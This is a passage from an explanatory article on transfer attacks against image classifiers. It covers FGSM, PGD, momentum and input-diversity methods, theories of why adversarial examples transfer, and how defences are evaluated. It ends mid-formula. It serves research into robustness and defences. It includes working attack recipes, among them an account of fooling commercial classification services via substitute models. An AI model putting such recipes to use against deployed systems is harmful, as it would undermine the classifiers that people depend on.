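# Transfer attacks and undefended baselines in the evaluation of adversarial defences

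## What is a transfer attack?

A transfer attack is a way of making a machine-learning model give wrong answers without access to its inner workings. The attacker uses one model, the surrogate, to construct a misleading input and submits it to another model, the target. The two models only need to do the same job. For example, an attacker might change the pixels of a dog photograph so slightly that a person still sees the same dog, but the surrogate labels it a cat. The target will often mislabel the photograph too.

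Researchers study transfer attacks as a threat to systems in use, and they also use them to test defences. A team with a new defence will often make misleading images using an undefended model, then report the share of those images that this model, the baseline, and the defended model each classify correctly. How the team made the images strongly affects how much we can learn about the defence from the gap between the two shares. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

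### Classifiers, loss and gradients

An image classifier takes an image, as a list of brightness values, and returns one label from a fixed list. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for each class, and returns the class with the highest probability.

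The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the loss, a measure of how badly the classifier does on an image, is small. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as −log p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y of the image x. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

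During training, a program computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter (the gradient) and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same procedure can hold the parameters fixed and compute the slope with respect to each of the 3,072 pixel values instead. The result shows whether raising each value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, so an attacker can use it to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

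### Adversarial examples and the budget

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′, within a distance ε of the original image x, that the classifier f labels incorrectly even though it labels x correctly. In symbols, f(x) = y but f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget, and all the images within it make up the ε-ball around x. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none of its values by more than ε.

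Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues allow 16/255 on ImageNet-style pictures. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, many experiments allow 0.3 of the full range, or about 77 steps. The digits stay legible despite this large change because they are close to pure black and white.

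The budget is a proxy for the requirement that a person can still recognise the picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which defeats any classifier.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder.

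### FGSM and PGD

The simplest attack that uses the gradient is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, and discards its steepness. The attack therefore raises a pixel value by the full ε if raising it increases the loss, and lowers it by ε if lowering it does. The attack needs only one gradient calculation.

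Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the average size of a weight is m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled from 0 to 1 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 96m. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them.

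FGSM relies on the slopes at the original image holding all the way to the edge of the ball, and often they do not. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. With the ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each value to stay within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255, as Kurakin and colleagues describe. Their version starts at the original image and is now usually called I-FGSM. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the ball. The extra steps make the attack much stronger. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a common image network, using its own gradients, it misclassified 49.2% of the images after FGSM and 99.6% after ten steps of I-FGSM.

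Neither method is guaranteed to find an adversarial example where one exists, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the peaks it reached were all of similar height. This is good evidence that PGD does not miss much on networks like theirs. On a network with less useful gradients, an attack may fail simply because it is weak.

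### Kinds of access

Both methods need the gradient of some model, but the attacker may not have the target's. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's gradient, architecture and parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. If the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it, the attack is adaptive.

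A query-based attacker cannot see the target model's internals but can send it inputs and read its outputs, which may be probabilities or only labels. With probabilities, the attacker can estimate a gradient by shifting the image slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the two scores. The attacker repeats this for many random directions and averages the results. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used this technique in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* on defences whose true gradients were of no use to an attacker.

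A transfer attacker uses neither the target's gradients nor its outputs. Fenaux and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat, since a company can keep its model's parameters secret and limit the number of queries, while a transfer attack needs only a single submission. However, Uesato and colleagues stress that success depends strongly on how similar the surrogate is to the target, and the attacker may know little about that similarity.

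The term "black-box" causes some confusion because NIST uses it for both query-based and transfer attacks, while Fenaux and colleagues use it only for attacks that send queries.

### One image, from surrogate to target

This example uses realistic settings from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The surrogate is ResNet-50 and the target is VGG-16, an older network with a different design. The attack has a budget of 16/255 and takes ten steps of 1.6/255.

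1. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.
2. ResNet-50 processes the photograph, and the attacker computes the loss for the label "dog" and its gradient with respect to every number.
3. The attacker moves each number 1.6 steps up or down, whichever raises the loss, and repeats the calculation on the altered picture nine more times. A red value of 120 that goes up every time ends at 136, the edge of the budget. One that goes up seven times and down three ends at 126.4.
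4. ResNet-50 now labels the picture "cat", which the attacker can check at home.
5. The attacker sends the finished picture to VGG-16. Nothing about VGG-16 has entered the calculation before this point.

The last step often fails. On the benchmark's 1,000 images, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the altered versions and VGG-16 only 36.5%. These rates include any images that the network would have misclassified unaltered. More elaborate attacks cause considerably more errors on VGG-16.

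Transfer attacks can also work on printed images seen through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed a picture of a washing machine and altered versions of it, then pointed a phone at the prints. The phone's classification app recognised the clean print but mislabelled the altered ones, even though the researchers had not used the app's model to build the attack.

### Kinds of defence

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express it as a minimum over a maximum:

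min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the parameters, S for the set of permitted changes δ, and E for the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change that does most damage to the current network. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD on the training images, with a budget of 8/255, and updated the parameters on the results. The network changes with each update, so the attack has to start again every time, and this makes the method expensive.

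Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the image before classification, by filtering it or generating a fresh version of it. Detection tries to recognise manipulated images and reject them. Provable defences give a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget can alter the answer for a given image. Some do this by formally verifying the network. Others use randomized smoothing, which bases the answer on many noisy copies of the image.

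According to NIST, adversarial training and randomized smoothing reduce accuracy, and formal verification requires heavy computation. NIST also warns that researchers in the field have a history of publishing defences that were evaluated against weak attacks and later broken by stronger ones.

### Early history

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST dates the first known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and mentions 2004 studies of attacks that fooled linear spam filters. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct misleading inputs, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did so independently in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

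Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" and reported that they transfer. In one experiment, they split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half, then altered the test images until the first network got all of them wrong. The other network trained on the first half got 26.2% of these images wrong, and the network trained on the second half got 5.9% wrong. Both networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered images, so the 5.9% was a small effect. Enlarging the alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1 of the brightness range raised the error rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size left them below 3%.

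Szegedy and colleagues found each adversarial example by a slow optimisation. A year later, FGSM needed only a single gradient, which made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images and compared it with an ordinary one. When they attacked each network using its own gradients, the ordinary network got 89.4% of the images wrong and the adversarially trained one 17.9%. When they transferred the attacks, images made on the ordinary network caused 19.6% errors in the adversarially trained one, and images made on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% errors in the ordinary one.

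Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, applied the idea to commercial services. They sent 150 digits to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a substitute network on the labels it returned, used the substitute's gradients to generate further informative images, and sent those for labelling too. After six rounds they ran FGSM on the substitute, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. When they started instead with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the figure was 78.72%. Attacks using substitutes built with 800 queries produced error rates of 96.19% on Amazon's classifier and 88.94% on Google's.

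These numbers are less alarming than they look. The researchers created the hosted classifiers themselves by uploading MNIST. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes that Google service, which is meant for customers' own data, from the ready-made image recogniser that Google trained on its own data. The budget was 0.3 of the brightness range, and the rates include the 5% to 8% of digits that the classifiers would have got wrong anyway. The substitutes also learned from the target's outputs, so the method is part query-based attack and part transfer attack.

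In the first experiments of a companion study, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow used no queries. They trained several different kinds of classifier on MNIST and passed adversarial examples between them. The deep neural network was the most robust, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the images were made on. The decision tree, which sorts its inputs by a series of yes-or-no thresholds and has no gradient for an attacker to follow, still misclassified 87.42% of the images made on a logistic regression, a simple linear model.

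## Why does an attack on one model fool another?

A transfer attack works when the changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the target's. For two linear classifiers, we can calculate exactly how much the models need to have in common. Deep networks are harder to analyse. Some researchers attribute transfer between them to the directions of their gradients, others to an overlap between the sets of images that mislead them, and others to fragile patterns in the data that both networks have learned to use.

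### Two linear models

Suppose a linear classifier sorts photographs into dogs and cats. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers "dog" if the total is positive. For a photograph x that does show a dog, this total is the margin by which the classifier is right:

margin = w · x + b

The attacker has a surrogate with weights wₛ. To lower its margin as far as the budget ε allows, the attacker moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight, as in FGSM:

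δ = −ε · sign(wₛ)

The attacker then submits the altered photograph to a target with weights wₜ. The target's margin changes by wₜ · δ, a sum with one term for each input. If the two models' weights for an input have the same sign, the margin falls by ε times the absolute value of the target's weight. If the signs differ, it rises by the same amount. Let ‖wₜ‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of the target's weights, and a the share of this sum that belongs to inputs where the signs agree. These inputs lower the margin by ε · a · ‖wₜ‖₁, and the others raise it by ε · (1 − a) · ‖wₜ‖₁. The margin therefore falls by

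ε · ‖wₜ‖₁ · (2a − 1)

If a is 1, the transfer attack does as much damage as a white-box attack. If a is 0.5, it does no damage, and below 0.5 it makes the target more confident of the right answer.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, scaled here from 0 to 1. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, then ‖wₜ‖₁ is 30.72, and a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers the margin by about 0.96. If the two models' weights have the same sign on 60% of the inputs, the transferred attack lowers the margin by a fifth as much, or about 0.19. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the margin by only ε · 0.01 · √3,072, or about 0.017, because its effects on different inputs mostly cancel out. The target therefore still labels an image with a margin of 0.15 correctly after the noise, but mislabels it after the transfer attack.

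In this example, any agreement above about 58% changes the answer. Larger images make transfer easier. With weights of equal size, the transferred drop grows with the number of inputs n, while the effect of noise grows only with √n, so the attack is (2a − 1) · √n times as strong as typical noise. With 60% agreement (a = 0.6), this is 11 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 78 times for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

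Two linear models trained on similar pictures would agree on the sign of a weight more often than not. If a pixel tends to be brighter in pictures of dogs, training on such pictures tends to give it a positive weight in either model.

### Aligned gradients

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but it does have a gradient at each image. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treated the target's loss as approximately linear near the original image. The calculation is then the same as for the linear models, with the gradient in place of the weights. It gives the neatest result when the budget limits the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

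increase in loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓₜ‖₂ · cos θ

Here ‖∇ℓₜ‖₂ is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the linear example, where all the weights had the same size, the cosine is 2a − 1, or 0.2.

The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues studied: the target's sensitivity and the alignment of the gradients. The third is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of data. If the loss would change a lot, the maximum that the attack finds may be an accident of one training run, and the target's loss may have no such maximum. They expected the losses of simpler surrogates to vary less, and so expected attacks made on those surrogates to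 transfer better.

To test this, they trained targets to tell 8s from 9s on 5,900 MNIST digits and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, then attacked 1,000 test digits. They repeated the experiment ten times. The models ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks, each in a more complex and a less complex version. For all five kinds of surrogate, attacks made on the simpler version transferred significantly better. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data did about as well. The cosine also correlated significantly with how close the transfer attack came to causing as much error as the white-box attack. The main findings held on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, where the attacker disguised malware by adding up to 30 features to it.

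Random forests, one of the targets in these experiments, take a vote among many decision trees, so they have no gradient and there is no angle to measure. They still misclassified many digits after small changes. One tree told 8s from 9s partly by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On DREBIN, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more robust. For random forests, the number of inputs the attack changes seems to matter more than whether the attack follows anything like a gradient.

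Alignment also cannot explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction, because the cosine is the same in both. In the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, attacks made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one about twice as often as the other way round. A difference in gradient size might account for this, so the cosine is of limited use on its own.

Recent evidence on whether gradient alignment explains transfer is mixed. *FlyHack* (2026) compares models based on the wiring of a fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. With a fixed budget, half of the attacks transferred between convolutional networks of the same size, although the average cosine between their gradients was −0.08. Between the fly models, the cosine was 0.14 and 61% of attacks transferred. When the budget instead depended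 on the source model, transfer was higher between the convolutional networks (29%) than between the fly models (15%). The convolutional figures are weak evidence because they come from only 24 yes-or-no outcomes, but they are hard to explain if alignment is the only cause of transfer.

Other measures of similarity do not predict transfer reliably either. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a possible correlation for three families of image networks (AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet) but none for two others (ResNet and RegNet). In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a shared underlying network mattered more for one attack and shared training data for another, so no single similarity score for a pair of models could capture both results.

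Gradient alignment explains transfer better for adversarially trained and other robust models. *RobustBlack* (2024) found, on 1,000 ImageNet images, that the gradients of robust targets align better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures are very different. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) instead uses maps of sensitive pixels for robust models, because these models' gradients are close to zero at most pixels.

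### Overlapping adversarial subspaces

The gradient is only one of the directions in which an attacker can change an input to fool a model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many directions at right angles to each other mislead a model, and how many of these also mislead a second model.

Suppose an attacker needs only a fraction α of the increase in loss that the gradient direction would give. Any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least α is then good enough. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² such directions can be good enough. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this many, rounded down, can be found if the image has enough inputs. An attacker who needs 15% of the full increase therefore has 44 perpendicular directions to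 choose from.

They tried this on two fully connected MNIST networks, in which every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. Each perturbation could have an ℓ₂ size of up to 5, or about 0.18 of the brightness range per pixel if spread evenly. An average digit had 44.28 perpendicular directions that misled the source network, and 24.87 of them also misled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, the kind people use on images. An average digit had 15.18 directions that misled the source, and only 2.24 of them transferred, although the mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

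The overlap suggests that the two models' decision boundaries, where the answer changes from one class to another, lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues also measured this distance. When they moved images in an adversarial direction, they reached the boundary of an MNIST network after an average distance of 1.64, and the boundary of a second network was only 0.32 away from the first. An attack that moves an image a distance of 5 will usually cross both. This fits the earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that larger alterations transfer much better.

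These results depend more on gradient alignment than they appear to. Every direction counted has a positive component along the surrogate's gradient, so many of them will transfer if the target's gradient points in a similar direction. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives conditions for such an overlap. Roughly, the differences between the models' predictions and between their slopes must be small relative to the gap between the models' more and less sensitive directions. The damage still depends on the target's sensitivity, as it does in the work of Demontis and colleagues.

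Some attacks transfer without any surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues took the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST and moved each digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own average to the other. A person can still read the results, though some contain a faint ghost of the other digit. All four types of model lost accuracy:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
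| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The attack uses only the data, so part of the shared weakness must come from the data. The convolutional network was the least affected, which suggests that the difference between averages is only a small part of what such a network relies on.

The same researchers then built a case where transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic model on 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. Next they set two pixels in the centre of every digit to values with the same sign for a 7 and opposite signs for a 3. A linear model cannot use this clue, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly. Small changes still fooled both retrained models, but the attacks no longer transferred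 in either direction. Two models can therefore be accurate and vulnerable on the same task without sharing a weakness, if they rely on different patterns.

### Shared fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary networks do tend to rely on the same patterns, and that many of these are invisible to people. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

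E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. An example would be a faint texture that is common in photographs of cats but that an attacker can add to a photograph of a dog. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it favours ears and tails over such a texture. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same textures, and an attack that alters these will fool both.

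To test whether adversarial changes really contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on images that looked mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They picked a wrong class for each training image and altered the image slightly until the network gave that class. A dog might become a "cat" while still looking like a dog.
3. They relabelled the altered image with the wrong class.
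4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

When they picked the wrong classes at random, the new network got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they always moved each class to the next one on the list, so the visible content of every training image pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. On a simplified ImageNet with nine classes, it got 87.9% right in the random version and 64.4% in the harder one.

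Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the harder version of the data. The architectures that scored higher on the real test set after this training were also more vulnerable, when trained normally, to attacks transferred from the original ResNet-50. This is the most direct evidence that shared features cause transfer, though it compares only five architectures and one source model. Ilyas and colleagues also suggest that these features explain the overlapping subspaces that Tramèr and colleagues found.

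Altering an image towards "cat" may add a little of what a person would recognise as a cat, which would be a simpler explanation for some of the accuracy in the random version. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. This objection is weaker against the harder version, because its robust features mostly point to the wrong class.

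Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a more serious problem by constructing adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one network rather than real patterns in the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples scored 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% in the harder version, somewhat below the original results. They then made examples that fooled one network but did not change the answers of identically trained copies. Networks trained on these scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. Examples that do not transfer seem to contain almost nothing that another network can learn from, as the feature explanation would predict.

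The share of adversarial examples that are quirks of one model depends on the attack budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and compared its outputs with those of four copies trained from different random starting points. They counted the successful attacks that moved the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real images of the two classes. These made up 39.6% of successful attacks at a budget of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. A very small attack may therefore succeed on the surrogate through a weakness that no other model has.

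The quirks are also unstable. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured ordinary adversarial images, the network still gave the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time. It did so only 3.9% of the time for the examples designed not to transfer, and usually went back to the correct label. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' view that attacks transfer poorly when they depend on irregularities in the surrogate's loss.

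But the copies all had the same architecture, so an attack that works on every copy may still fail on a different architecture. Networks from the same family tend to be more alike. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer strongly from a small version to a larger one within the DenseNet, EfficientNet and vision transformer families, and attributes this to similar learned features.

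*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim about fragile features to medical scans. But according to the summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), Li and colleagues objected in 2023 that these features are useful only to networks trained on labelled examples. If so, the features are shortcuts that come as much from that kind of training as from the data. This matters little for transfer between ordinary classifiers, which all learn from labels, but it is a reason not to expect the same transfer between models trained in very different ways.

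### Features that interfere with each other

The feature explanation leaves open why a small change should affect so many features at once. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Networks often have to do this, and they then cannot keep all the features at right angles to each other. As a result, turning up one feature partly turns others up or down, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects to change the answer.

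In one experiment, small artificial networks had to represent more classes than they had dimensions, such as seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs for different classes were unrelated, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were related in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern linked all the classes, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

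The demonstration is clear, but its transfer rates come from artificial data. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues found that the pattern of interference was similar across training runs. It predicted the structure of attacks with a correlation of 0.89 when ten classes had to share two dimensions, but only 0.16 when there were ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not claim that it is necessary.

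An attack on the input can transfer between two networks even if their internal representations differ. For example, rotating a network's internal representation and adjusting the next layer to match leaves its answers unchanged, so every attack on its input still works. But a change made directly to the internal representation loses most of its effect after a random rotation. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, calculated that in H dimensions it keeps on average only about √(2/(πH)) of its effect, or about 3.5% for 512 dimensions, and is as likely to help the rotated network as to harm it.

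They also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks on the pixels transferred between networks with little or no loss of effectiveness, while attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. The occasional exceptions were attacks on the earliest layer tested, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. This may be why comparing networks' internal activity is a poor guide to whether attacks will transfer.

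### Why targeted attacks transfer less

Most of these experiments count any wrong answer as a success. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a targeted attack as transferring only if the surrogate and the target both give the attacker's label. On ImageNet, only one of the 999 wrong answers then counts. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that Liu and colleagues found untargeted examples transfer much better than targeted ones on such data.

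The gradient alignment measured by Demontis and colleagues predicts only that the target's loss on the correct label will rise, not which label will replace it. The subspaces measured by Tramèr and colleagues have the same limitation, because every misclassification counts, whichever label results.

The weak transfer of targeted attacks is harder to account for with the feature explanation. If an attack adds real cat features to a picture of a dog, and the target model uses the same features, it should classify the picture as a cat. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated their comparison of five architectures with targeted attacks, those that learned more from the altered images were again more vulnerable. This helps explain why some architectures are easier to fool than others, but not why the target model so often fails to output the attacker's chosen label.

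Untargeted attacks may transfer more easily than targeted ones partly because their condition for success is weaker. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine margins for a picture of a dog, one against each wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds if any of these margins falls below zero, while a targeted attack has to raise the score for "cat" above those of all nine other classes. Partial agreement between the models could easily be enough to stop "dog" from scoring highest without being enough to make "cat" do so. Interference between features makes targeted transfer harder still. When Stevinson and colleagues altered a truck so that a network would call it a car, the change also strengthened "ship" and weakened "horse". In another network with a different arrangement of features, the same change might make "ship" score highest.

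Targeted attacks can transfer well when the models are very similar. Gupta and colleagues tried targeted pixel attacks on their ten networks, using a single alteration to move 20 images from one class to another chosen class. But those networks shared an architecture and training data, and the perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, compared with about 0.03 in a typical CIFAR-10 experiment.

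## How are transferable attacks made, and how often do they succeed?

Researchers have published more than a hundred methods for making transfer attacks, and the best succeed far more often than plain I-FGSM. Most of the methods keep I-FGSM's basic loop but compute the gradient differently, so that the attack depends less on the peculiarities of one surrogate.

### Why extra steps can weaken a transfer attack

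Taking more steps makes an attack stronger against the surrogate but can make it weaker against other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) used the ImageNet network Inception-v3 as the surrogate, with a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 images that all their networks had classified correctly. A single step of FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3% of the images and a related network, Inception-v4, on 28.2%. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on every image, but Inception-v4 on only 22.8%.

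Dong and colleagues call this overfitting. Besides the weaknesses it shares with other networks, each network has small regions of inputs that it misclassifies and the others don't. A single large step reaches such a region only by luck. An attack that recomputes the gradient at every step can follow the surrogate's loss into one and stay there, producing an image that fools only the surrogate.

Making an adversarial example has been compared to training a model. The surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target to the test data, so an attack that transfers is like a model that generalises. Many of the remedies for poor transfer are standard ways to make trained models generalise better.

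### Momentum

The momentum attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of the gradients from all the steps so far and follows the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops a step with unusually steep slopes from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep at each step. With μ = 0, the attack is the same as I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues found that transfer was best at about μ = 1, where every past gradient counts equally.

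Suppose the normalised slopes for one pixel value are +3, −1 and −1 over three steps, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM raises the value once and lowers it twice. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 1, so MI-FGSM raises it all three times. Momentum thus keeps a brief change of slope near one of the surrogate's pockets from diverting the attack. In the Inception experiment, adding momentum raised the attack's success on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled the surrogate every time.

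Part of this gain may come simply from changing the images more. Dong and colleagues point out that steadier directions make the total change larger, because fewer steps cancel out, and later measurements support this. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave 24 attacks the same budget of 16/255 and measured how far each one altered the images. The figures for MI-FGSM correspond to about twice the mean squared change of PGD. Momentum therefore makes the steps use more of the permitted budget, as well as improving their direction.

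### Averaging over nearby images

Another way to avoid a narrow pocket is to look at the gradient around the current image as well as at it. Variance tuning samples random images x′ close to x and computes how their average gradient differs from the gradient at x:

V(x) = E[ ∇L(f(x′), y) ] − ∇L(f(x), y)

The attack then adds V(x) to the gradient before the momentum update. The two gradient terms at x cancel, so in this form the attack follows the average gradient of the neighbourhood. If high loss is confined to a tiny region, most samples fall outside that region and it has little influence. Sampling increases computing time, since twenty samples need about twenty gradient calculations per step.

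The gradient relevance attack (GRA) also averages nearby gradients, and it penalises pixels whose direction flips from one step to the next. Related methods search for an altered image whose loss stays high even after the small change that would lower it most.

### Random changes to the picture

The input-diversity attack, DI, shows the surrogate a slightly different version of the picture at each step. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, took the idea from data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly cropped or resized pictures. The update is

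xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(T(xₜ; p)), y)) )

With probability p, T resizes the picture to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions; otherwise it leaves the picture unchanged. Xie and colleagues enlarged pictures of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 329, padded them to 330 and set p to 0.5. Changes that work across many positions and sizes therefore build up more than changes that work only when, say, a dog's ear lies on exactly the right pixels.

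In their experiments, with a budget of 15/255, the success rate of attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 14.8% for I-FGSM to 35.5% for DI and 63.9% for DI with momentum. Zhao and colleagues measured almost the same pixel distortion for DI as for PGD, so larger changes do not explain DI's gain. The gain depends on the surrogate, since Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that random resizing helps with ordinary surrogates but hurts with an adversarially trained one.

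Many later attacks use other transformations. TI shifts the picture, SI repeatedly halves its pixel values, and Admix blends in a faint picture from another class. Some more recent attacks cut the picture into blocks and shuffle them, and others learn which combination of transformations to apply at each step.

### Attacking features instead of answers

The last layers of a network are often specific to that network, while the middle layers tend to respond to more general patterns. Feature-level attacks therefore replace the usual loss with a distance between the middle-layer responses to the altered and original pictures:

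maximise d( fₗ(x′), fₗ(x) )

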